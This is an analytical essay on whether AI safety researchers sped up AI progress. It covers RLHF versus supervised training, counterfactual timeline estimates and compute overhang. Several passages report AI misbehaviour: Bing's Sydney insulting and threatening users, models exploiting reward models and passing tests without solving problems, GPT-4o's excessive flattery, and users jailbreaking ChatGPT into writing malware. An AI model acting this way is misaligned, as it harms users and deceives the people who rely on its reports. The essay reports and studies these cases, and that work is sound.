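OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3.5 that allow a nearly direct comparison of models with and without RLHF. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* reports that, by OpenAI's own description, text-davinci-002 received only supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 received RLHF. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the supervised and RLHF models on several tasks. One was to label 250 restaurant and business reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four examples in the prompt, the supervised model labeled 91.6% correctly and the RLHF model 87.2%. Without examples, the RLHF model was more than 30% more accurate than the supervised one, and about as accurate as the supervised model with examples. The RLHF model was also much better at writing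 rhyming poems, but it was wordier. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average, against 23 for the supervised model.

Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for the new model, so it had an interest in a good result. But its reviews test suggests why both sides could find evidence for their views in the same models. Developers who put examples in every prompt would see little or no improvement, while people who just typed a question, as nearly everyone who tried ChatGPT did, would see a lot. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons and considered the differences real but modest. That is probably fair as an average over tasks, but it may understate how much the differences mattered to beginners.

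The comparison has two flaws. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the newer one may have had better data as well as a different method. The supervised model had also learned from human ratings, because the examples it was trained to imitate included outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using people's judgements, and RLHF was the more elaborate one.

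The dispute matters less for judging the safety researchers, because OpenAI's supervised training also came largely from the Alignment team, which hired and instructed the contractors and collected the customers' prompts. If Christiano is right that good supervised data would have been enough, his former colleagues still deserve much of the credit, or the blame, for showing what good data looked like. Researchers elsewhere were already doing supervised training on instructions, as in FLAN and T0, but InstructGPT's labellers liked the results much less than OpenAI's.

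### Rare failures and Microsoft's Sydney

Most of these tests measure how good a typical answer is. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also has to consider its worst answers, because people share those. If ChatGPT's 13 million daily visitors had each received one answer, and one answer in 100,000 had been outrageous, 130 visitors a day would have received an outrageous answer. A test of a thousand prompts would almost certainly have found none. Labellers for InstructGPT noted sexual content, violence and harmful advice, but these were so rare that Ouyang and colleagues could not tell whether RLHF had reduced them.

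Another participant in the 2023 argument suggested that RLHF made only a modest difference to good answers and a larger one to bad answers, and that the bad ones largely determine whether a company dares to launch. ChatGPT's early record gives this some support. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the model had learned to refuse many requests just from training on human preferences. People soon got it to write malware and offensive songs anyway, but they usually needed convoluted prompts. RLHF was not the only protection, though, since OpenAI also asked staff and outsiders to try to break the model before launch and used a separate filter to warn about or block some content.

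Microsoft's Bing chatbot may have shown what happens without RLHF. Microsoft added the chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. This often happened in long conversations, and many of the users weren't trying to make it misbehave. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

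In a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. The dates are consistent with this. Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model* reports that OpenAI showed Microsoft a model much more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022. OpenAI then spent about six months tuning GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, so Microsoft could easily have had a version from before the tuning. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

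Gwern came to regard the hypothesis as confirmed, but the public evidence doesn't confirm it. The warning doesn't show which training method Microsoft had used or skipped. A Microsoft manager mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" in March 2023, which shows that RLHF played some part by then, but not what happened in February. The stronger base model and the live search results in Sydney's prompts could also have contributed to its behaviour.

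Habryka thought the case supported him, because if Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, it had ended up with a product he called economically unviable. Christiano accepted that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly, but argued that supervised training can do much better. For example, Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

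Microsoft's behaviour suggests that the company and its users would tolerate a chatbot with serious flaws, at least once ChatGPT had shown how popular one could be. *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* reports that users in India had called Sydney rude as early as November 2022, yet Microsoft launched it widely three months later. After the scandal, Microsoft kept the chatbot running with shorter conversations. It is harder to know whether Microsoft or anyone else would have tolerated the same embarrassment before ChatGPT's success.

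### Later experiments without reinforcement learning

*LIMA*, published in May 2023 by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested how little fine-tuning a chatbot needs. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning or a reward model. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 43%.

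Zhou and colleagues also tested conversation, which Fedus thought had mattered so much. The first version of their model was trained without any dialogues of several turns, and 45% of its replies in such dialogues were excellent. After they added 30 example dialogues to the training data, the figure rose to 76%. A strong pretrained model apparently needs very few examples to learn to hold a conversation.

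This is good evidence for Christiano's view of typical answers, but much weaker evidence about embarrassing ones. Zhou and colleagues gave the model 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe, a rate far too low for a product with millions of users. They warned that the model was less robust than commercial ones and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak answer. They also had advantages that OpenAI lacked in 2022. Their base model was newer, and ChatGPT had already shown how an assistant should sound. Some of their examples were popular posts from question-and-answer sites, so readers' votes had helped to select them.

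Another alternative keeps the human comparisons but drops the reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in 2023 as *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO. They started from the best possible policy under RLHF's penalty, which weights each output's original probability by e^(r/β). Rearranging that formula, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one, gives the reward in terms of an output's probability before and after training:

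r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

As before, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model. The last term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β ln [π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − β ln [π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)] )

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability. A developer can adjust the model directly until this formula predicts people's choices, without a separate reward model or trial and error. If people choose A over B 69% of the time and β is 0.1, the model's odds of producing A rather than B must become about 3,000 times the original model's odds. A perfectly trained RLHF policy would reach the same odds.

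Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summarization task that OpenAI had used in 2020. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for summaries from ordinary RLHF. DPO was also much simpler to run, and developers of open models adopted it widely. It shows that the reinforcement learning in RLHF was replaceable. But Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF's objective and trained it on the same kind of comparisons, so it doesn't show how a company would have managed in 2022 if nobody had worked on human preferences.

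Christiano is probably right that OpenAI could have made a popular chatbot with supervised training if it had put a lot of effort into the data. The chat format and free access explain more of ChatGPT's sudden success than RLHF does. Habryka was right about a bottleneck in a broader sense, because GPT-3 was hard for most people to use until somebody trained it on human judgements of some kind. RLHF was an effective way to do that and may have prevented many bad answers, but the evidence on rare failures is too limited to show that it was necessary.

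### Human feedback in current training

Companies have put much more work into fine-tuning since ChatGPT. In May 2024 Patel noted that the latest GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on a chess-style rating of chatbots, which means people would prefer its answers to the original's about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to the training done after pretraining, including better data and more rounds of collecting it.

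The largest change since then is that much of the reinforcement learning no longer uses human preferences. If a computer can check the answer to a problem, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, developers can reward the model for getting it right. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this openly in January 2025. It trained its R1-Zero model on such problems without any human examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Automatic checks avoid the mistakes human raters make when they are tired or swayed by a confident tone, although models still find ways to pass a test without solving the problem properly.

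DeepSeek did use preferences for R1, the version it meant people to use. But it added them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. With longer training on preferences, the model began to exploit the reward model. The preferences for helpfulness came from another AI model, so people's influence was indirect. In 2022, Anthropic had begun replacing some human ratings with an AI's judgements based on written principles, a method it calls constitutional AI.

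The leading companies publish little about how they train their newest models, so outsiders in 2026 don't know exactly how much of that training relies on human feedback. It is still clearly useful where no program can mark the answer, as with tone, advice, creative writing and decisions about what to refuse. It can also go wrong in the way Christiano worried about. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

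## Whether it would have happened anyway, and how much sooner it came

Companies that sell chatbots need them to do what customers ask, so somebody would almost certainly have trained one on people's judgements by now, even if OpenAI's safety team had never existed. Somebody would probably have built very large language models by now too. But without the safety researchers, both could have come months or years later, which their defenders sometimes leave out.

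Counterfactual acceleration is the size of that gap:

acceleration = date without the work − actual date

If a group gets a result in May 2020 that the next team would have got in May 2021, the acceleration is twelve months. It would be zero only if the next team would have finished on the same day. Christiano thinks his own effect was small, but he agrees with his critics that bringing a result forward counts as an effect. When a commenter argued that RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway, he answered that making things happen sooner is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

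Nobody can observe when these advances would have come without the safety-motivated researchers' work, so every estimate of how much sooner the advances came averages over several possible histories. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the next team was six months behind, a 30% chance that it was eighteen months behind and a 20% chance that it was four years behind. The expected acceleration is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 18 + 0.2 × 48 = 18 months, and more than half of that comes from the four-year delay, the least likely case. Two people can agree on the most likely delay and still give very different estimates, because one of them thinks a long delay is more probable.

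### Large models at other laboratories

In May 2020, only sparse models were close to GPT-3 in size. A sparse model uses only a small part of its network for each token, so it can have a huge number of parameters and still take little compute to train.

The gap in compute was smaller. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated how much electricity it took to train several large models:

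| Model | Developer | Parameters | Energy for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | 86 MWh |
| Meena | Google | 2.6 billion | 232 MWh |
| GShard-600B | Google | 600 billion (sparse) | 24 MWh |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 1,287 MWh |

GPT-3 took 5.5 times as much energy as Meena, a chatbot that Google presented in January 2020, but Google's chips did more arithmetic for the same electricity. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on a later chatbot, reports 3.55 × 10²³ operations for 451 MWh on the type of chip used for Meena. At that efficiency, Meena's 232 MWh would have been enough for about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, more than half of GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³. Meena's real figure is probably lower, because Google's software is likely to have improved between the two models. Still, Google had spent a broadly comparable amount of compute on one language model several months before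 GPT-3.

So the claim that no other laboratory scaled text models as hard is true of model size but much less true of compute. Google had trained a small model on conversation for a very long time and built an enormous sparse model for translation, but it had not put the same resources into one very large general model to see what new abilities appeared. That experiment would have taken only about two weeks on 10,000 chips.

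The growth in model size gives a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion a year later. If the largest models had kept growing elevenfold a year, one of GPT-3's size would have appeared in early 2021, eight or nine months after GPT-3. Without OpenAI, the gap would probably have been longer, because each step cost far more than the last and GPT-2 had already encouraged others to build larger models.

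Other laboratories built models of this size soon after GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, for 920 hours in November and December 2020. DeepMind published the results a year later, which made it look much further behind than it was. LaMDA took slightly more compute than GPT-3. GLaM, a sparse Google model with seven times GPT-3's parameters, got better scores with 2.8 times less energy, according to Google's paper *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022).

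These projects are good evidence that Google and DeepMind were able to do the work, but weaker evidence that either would have chosen to do it without GPT-3, which had already shown that it was worthwhile. Gopher is also a poor example of an independent project because Irving, one of its authors, had brought the case for scaling from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019.

The critics' best evidence is that Google's leaders didn't commit the company to very large models until ChatGPT came out. Ellen adds that Google held back from training on copyrighted text. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for the technology without a clear account of its uses. Hao came to think that the same was largely true of Silicon Valley outside OpenAI.

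But a company can let a research team train a very large model without staking its future on the technology, as Google did with PaLM. Google's caution would probably have delayed a popular chatbot more than it would have delayed a model as capable as GPT-3.

Critics also tend to overlook the most likely replacement for the safety researchers, the rest of OpenAI. Without Amodei's group, Radford and Sutskever might have reached GPT-3's size in two or three smaller steps. A delay of about a year seems plausible, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

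### Human feedback at other laboratories

Habryka argued in 2023 that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He did not count Anthropic because many of the same people worked there.

DeepMind had trained a chatbot with human feedback by September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, which looks up evidence with Google Search. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Some people chose the best of several replies, while others tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of judgement and used them for reinforcement learning. People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Its evidence supported its factual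 answers 78% of the time.

Sparrow appeared two months before ChatGPT, so DeepMind was not far behind on the method. But Irving was the Sparrow paper's last author, and the paper presents debate as a possible next step, so it belongs to the same research programme, carried on at a different company.

Glaese and colleagues also compare Sparrow with other chatbots of the time. Google's LaMDA used supervised learning and ranking, in which the model drafts several replies and a classifier helps pick one. Meta's SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3 didn't use reinforcement learning either. Anthropic's chatbot was the only other one they describe as trained by reinforcement learning from human preferences. Teams outside the circle of safety-motivated researchers were building chatbots and collecting people's ratings of them, but they had not settled on RLHF.

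To Habryka, this suggests that RLHF depended on a few people, while Christiano thinks that if nobody had adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Google's FLAN shows that others were working on the same problem with supervised training. The most independent example of RLHF itself is the 2019 summariser by Böhm and colleagues. It was small, but it makes a delay of many years hard to believe.

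They also disagreed about Schulman. Christiano expected that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have built ChatGPT's training or something equally good without any earlier RLHF work. Habryka did not count this as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted that he would have stopped, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman might also have started later if the safety group had not helped to build GPT-3, because by Christiano's account he turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded.

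Commercial demand makes it more likely that someone else would have done the same work. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic scenarios and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. Scores for misbehaviour fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though not at xAI. This fairly describes a market in which many companies sell similar assistants, but it applies much less to 2019, when that market barely existed and companies felt little pressure to make language models obedient.

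RLHF therefore looks easier to replace than the decision to build GPT-3. Christiano comes close to saying this, since he finds the case against safety researchers stronger for their part in training large language models than for their part in RLHF.

### Christiano's estimate of a few days

Christiano guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it. He puts himself among the 100 people who accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten. If the figure was 0.3% and the work lasted three and a half years, then:

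0.003 × 3.5 × 365 days ≈ 4 days

At 0.2% the answer is under three days, and at 0.5% a little over six. Christiano accepts that this is a large effect for one person and that people shouldn't dismiss it. He added the estimate to his defence of RLHF long after publication, because readers had interpreted his position in very different ways.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.3% is a guess, and it covers only Christiano. Eight people with the same effect would together speed things up by about a month. Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3, presumably did more than the average member of the group.

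Adding up each person's effect can also give the wrong total for the group. If either of two engineers could have run a project alone, removing one would cause no delay, so their individual effects add up to zero even though removing both would stop the project. If the project needed both, removing either would stop it, and the sum would be too large because it counts the same delay twice. OpenAI could probably have covered for one missing safety researcher much more easily than for all of them, so the group's effect may be larger than the sum suggests.

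### How much ChatGPT's release was worth

In their 2023 argument, Habryka and Christiano tried to quantify ChatGPT's effect. Habryka first compared it to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, because ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's value and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano thought this was far too high, because the public would have found out how good language models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also objected that if every important event received this much credit, the total would be many times the amount of money there was to explain, since OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment and the transformer could also be credited with the same money. He preferred to ask how much money had come sooner, and how much sooner.

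Habryka then explained that he was counting all investment in AI, including internal spending at companies like Google, which he put at $200–500 billion in 2023. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year and that products accounted for half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. On those figures, ChatGPT's $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of the variation due to products.

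Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and was probably happy to agree with him under that definition. He also corrected his own objection, since the variances of the events, which are squares, must add up to the total variance. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent events could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

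An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of the total, so if progress were proportional to spending, spending that much more for one year would save 2–5% of a year, or about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano expected diminishing returns, so he put the effect of a single year's increase at under a week. Allowing for everything else, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

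Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, making it three to five times as effective. Multiplying Christiano's starting figure of one to two weeks for a lasting increase by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Most of the rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

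The top of Habryka's range, 16 weeks, looks too high as a direct effect. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have excited the public and investors anyway, an effect of 16 weeks would mean that each week of earlier excitement brought AGI a full week closer. But the leading companies would have continued their research during those weeks. Habryka could still be right if the race took a worse form because of how it started.

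Another participant doubted the investment figures. If four companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars going on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a staff of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. A combined total nearer $50 billion for the big companies seemed more realistic. The lower total makes ChatGPT matter more, because $10 billion is 20% of $50 billion. A moderate change in one uncertain input can therefore change the answer several-fold.

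### Estimates in years

Ellen guesses, based on the reluctance of Google, Meta and the Chinese companies, that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That may well be right. But the guess is about the effect of OpenAI as a whole, including Altman's fundraising and Sutskever's belief in scale, and about the timing of a chatbot rather than AI powerful enough to threaten anyone.

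Some people have tried to estimate how much the whole safety movement, which had a part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, has sped up the arrival of AGI. In an online discussion in 2023, one participant guessed five years, and another had thought that people believed it was between 10 and 40 years. A third gave only about a 3% chance that the movement had brought AGI forward by more than a decade.

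Falling hardware prices are the main reason to doubt the very long estimates. Video games and other industries would have kept paying for better chips. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, an experiment costs a sixteenth as much after a decade, and far more people can afford to try it. One participant argued that even if the movement had put AI research ten years ahead, AGI would have come less than four years later without the movement, because latecomers would have had much better hardware.

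*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a similar history. In a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or anyone worried about AGI, cloud companies treat language models as dull infrastructure, and the first trillion-parameter model comes years later than it did in ours. Then the big companies notice that scaling works. By 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on newer hardware and have mostly caught up. The essay describes itself as a story and not evidence, but it illustrates how a lead of several years at one milestone can shrink to almost nothing at a later one.

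These are the main estimates side by side:

| Who made the estimate | What they imagine removing | Milestone | How much sooner it came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
| Ellen | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
| Participants in the 2023 discussion | The AI safety movement | AGI | Mostly years, with some guesses above a decade |

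None of these estimates covers the safety researchers at OpenAI as a group, which is what the dispute is about. The group's effect should be larger than Christiano's alone and smaller than OpenAI's as a whole, but that leaves a range from days to years.

### A small share of all researchers

Christiano has a general reason to expect that safety researchers sped up AI only a little. They are a small fraction of the people working on it, most of them are not trying to speed it up, and adding people to a crowded field brings diminishing returns. He also thinks capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what shortens timelines. The rest includes better chips, experience with products and the training of new researchers.

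*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study, attributes most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Google researchers invented the transformer for translation, independently of OpenAI's safety team. That supports Christiano's view that the fundamentals lay outside the safety researchers' work. But the study measures how efficiently developers used compute, whereas the safety researchers contributed mainly by persuading people to use much more of it.

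Staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a reply to Christiano in early 2023. They argued that a field quickly picks up every good idea only when many well-informed people are competing to find it. Few researchers worked on the most advanced language models before ChatGPT, and those who did faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one group could have gone unused for a long time. They added that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher excused one in this way.

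Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this for a few years before it became widely known, and companies then began training models to do it. Christiano doubted that AI Dungeon was the source. He thought the technique spread when models such as PaLM became good enough to benefit from it, and that any delay had almost no effect on timelines.

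The small-share argument works better for RLHF than for GPT-3. Most AI researchers in 2019 were not trying to build very large general models, so they don't belong in the comparison. The safety group made up a large share of the people who built GPT-3 and most of those who ran its pretraining. Christiano allows that the details of a particular case can override his general expectation, and GPT-3 is the most likely exception.

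### Whether early gains compound

Conjecture's staff also argued that a small early gain can have a large effect later, because progress builds on itself. In their example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to $12.4 billion after ten years.

That is true of the money, but it doesn't follow that the time saved grows too. Suppose capability grows exponentially, as C₀e^(kt), and a discovery raises it at once by a fraction g. From then on, AI reaches every level sooner by the same amount:

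time saved = ln(1 + g) / k

The formula does not depend on how many years have passed since the discovery. If total investment was $200 billion and was also growing by 20% a year, the extra $2 billion adds 1% both at the start and ten years later. In both cases, the time saved is ln 1.01 / ln 1.2 = 0.055 years, or 20 days.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected to a Conjecture graph that showed a supposedly small gain bringing catastrophe much closer. He pointed out that the gain was as large as everything the rest of the field would achieve in a third to a half of the time remaining. Conjecture's staff replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that people rarely know at the time how big their contribution is.

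Shah's objection does not depend on growth being exponential. Let f(C) be the speed of progress when capability is at level C. A jump from C₁ to C₂ saves

∫ dC / f(C), taken from C₁ to C₂

which is exactly the time the field would have needed to cover that distance. This holds even if progress keeps getting faster, as long as its speed depends only on the current level. In that case a year's lead stays a year's lead.

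The lead shrinks if some inputs take years to produce however impressive AI looks, as chip factories and trained researchers do. Christiano finds it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. But a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies technological forecasting, described preliminary work in which large advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to slow the percentage growth that followed. The work was unpublished and came with several caveats, so it gives only limited reason to doubt that the lead shrinks.

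Applying Christiano's ratio to GPT-3 gives a much larger figure than a few days. If the safety group brought a model of that size forward by a year, and half of that lead lasted, powerful AI would come six months sooner, which is nearly fifty times his estimate for himself. Both the year and the half are guesses, but the calculation shows how months could be a reasonable estimate for the group even if days is reasonable for one member.

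The lead grows only if the work makes later progress permanently faster. Speeding up progress by 1% saves less than four days if it lasts one year and about five weeks if it lasts ten. The critics' case for a large effect therefore depends less on compounding in general than on whether GPT-3 and ChatGPT brought in money and people who stayed.

### New money and new competitors

Where the money goes can matter as much as the amount. Habryka has previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications shortens timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. Suppose 5% of ordinary AI investment goes to research on the most advanced systems, compared with 40% of the investment that ChatGPT attracted. Relative to a dollar spent entirely on that research, an average dollar of ordinary investment then has an effect of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.145, and an average dollar of the new investment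 has an effect of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1, or 0.46. The new dollar shortens timelines about three times as much as the ordinary one, which is the low end of the multiplier Habryka used. If the new money mostly went into applications, the multiplier would be close to 1.

It is also unclear what determines when investors and companies enter. If they react to public excitement and then need a fixed time to hire people and buy chips, an earlier ChatGPT would bring their whole effort forward. If they respond instead to what the best model can do and how much it earns, ChatGPT's timing made little difference once GPT-4 was on its way. Both probably matter, because new companies need time to get started but also want to see revenue.

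A new competitor can also affect what other labs do. One critic guessed in 2023 that over nine months, Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines by three to five months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Someone else replied that releasing a product some months sooner doesn't bring powerful AI forward by the same number of months, especially when the underlying research would have continued anyway.

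*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic probably shortened timelines significantly, but that Anthropic has had little effect since then because several companies are already racing. The writer thinks Anthropic still puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less testing, but worries more that another company openly pursuing AGI makes the goal seem real to governments and rivals that had not yet joined the race.

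## Whether earlier progress made AI more dangerous

Critics generally assume that each month of speed-up leaves one month less for safety work. In OpenAI's early years, many people there doubted this because they worried about an overhang, a build-up of unused potential that could lead to sudden progress later. If they were right, moving faster early on left some extra time for safety work later, when it could be more useful.

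### From better chips to a sudden jump

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, explains the worry with an imaginary five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers stop training larger models, but chip makers go on improving their chips.
2. When the ban ends, the same money buys much more compute than before.
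3. Developers skip several sizes of model and train a far larger one straight away.
4. Safety researchers, companies and governments get little time to learn from the sizes in between.

A company that scales up more slowly than it could builds up a smaller reserve in the same way.

Christiano would much rather live in a world where training the first transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society as a whole) costs $10 billion than in one where it costs $1 billion. If the richest company can spend $50 billion, it can follow the first success with a run five times larger if the first cost $10 billion, but fifty times larger if it cost $1 billion. Many more organisations could also afford to copy the first success at the lower cost.

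If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, cheaper chips alone would take a little over eight years to make a training run ten times cheaper. A one-year delay, which is plausible for GPT-3, would cut the price of a $10 billion run to about $7.6 billion. Better algorithms would cut it further, though researchers find some of those only by working with large models.

Christiano similarly argued that if safety researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they recognized what the models could do. He concluded that these effects together "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down. That still leaves a small benefit from delay, so he was arguing that the speed-up did little harm, which is a weaker claim than that it helped.

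Altman made the stronger claim in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that a gradual transition gives institutions time to understand AI and regulate it. He also sorted possible futures by how soon AGI arrives and how quickly much more powerful systems follow it (the speed of take-off). According to the passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow take-off. Altman expected an early AGI to leave less of a compute overhang and to make coordination easier.

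One reader of that passage found the first reason puzzling, because if AGI arrived very soon, companies could still spend far more on compute, leaving plenty of room for a sudden jump. Another reader replied that Altman was probably imagining a ten-year pause, after which AGI might run on a small cluster of much better chips. Both could be right. Reaching AGI early limits the overhang from cheap chips, but there can still be an overhang from unspent money unless companies have already spent heavily.

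### When a delay would backfire

Suppose a delay adds d months now, but developers later catch up by c months. If v is the value to safety of a month at each stage, then:

net benefit of the delay = d × v(early) − c × v(late)

Christiano has suggested that perhaps half of a lead in AI progress lasts. On that assumption, delaying progress by a year would add twelve early months and remove six later ones. The delay would do net harm only if a later month were worth more than twice as much as an early one.

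The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, argues that developers would catch up much less after a pause than proponents of the overhang argument expect. Progress needs chips, algorithms, infrastructure and skilled staff, and a pause would reduce demand for all of them, so chip makers would invest less and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would also have to do some of the postponed work in sequence, however much money they had. The essay adds that people who want more time with advanced models often expect the last stage before superintelligence to take only a couple of years. They would lose much of that time to a pause only if developers used up the whole overhang within months, or a year at most.

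A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Hardware would improve 64-fold, algorithms would improve by as much again, and companies would be willing to spend eight times more:

64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

The first run after the pause could therefore use the equivalent of more than 30,000 times the old compute. But the hardware figure depends on Nvidia releasing a new generation of graphics cards every year, each four times better at running models. Nvidia released the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, 27 months apart. At that pace, with the same fourfold gain per generation, hardware would improve about sixfold in three years, and the total would fall to about 3,000 times. That would still be a very large increase, if algorithms kept improving and budgets kept growing during a pause.

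Heninger looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that technologies are usually limited by research, so a pause stops all progress. AI may instead be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that resumed large training runs would catch up with where it would have been or only return to its old rate of progress.

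### Who was paying for the chips

Compute gets cheaper during a delay in AI only if other customers pay for better chips. Nvidia's annual accounts show how much this changed:

| Year ending in January | Total revenue | Revenue from data centres | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $11.7 billion | $2.9 billion | 25% |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $15.0 billion | 56% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $115.2 billion | 88% |
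| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $193.7 billion | 90% |

In the first of those years, just before GPT-2, video games brought in more than half of Nvidia's revenue. Its chips would have kept improving whether or not anyone trained a large language model, so the overhang argument was reasonable for the period when the safety researchers did most of their work. The argument is much weaker now that most of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI, because a slowdown in AI would probably slow investment in hardware too.

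The same figures count against the idea that fast progress uses up a reserve of chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about thirteenfold in the three years after ChatGPT. Part of that growth came from higher prices, but Nvidia and its suppliers also expanded production enormously. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argues that Altman's plans to increase the supply of chips contradict the overhang argument, since anyone who feared an excess of compute would want fewer chips. Commenters on Altman's statement also suspected that he had thought of the argument after deciding what he wanted to do.

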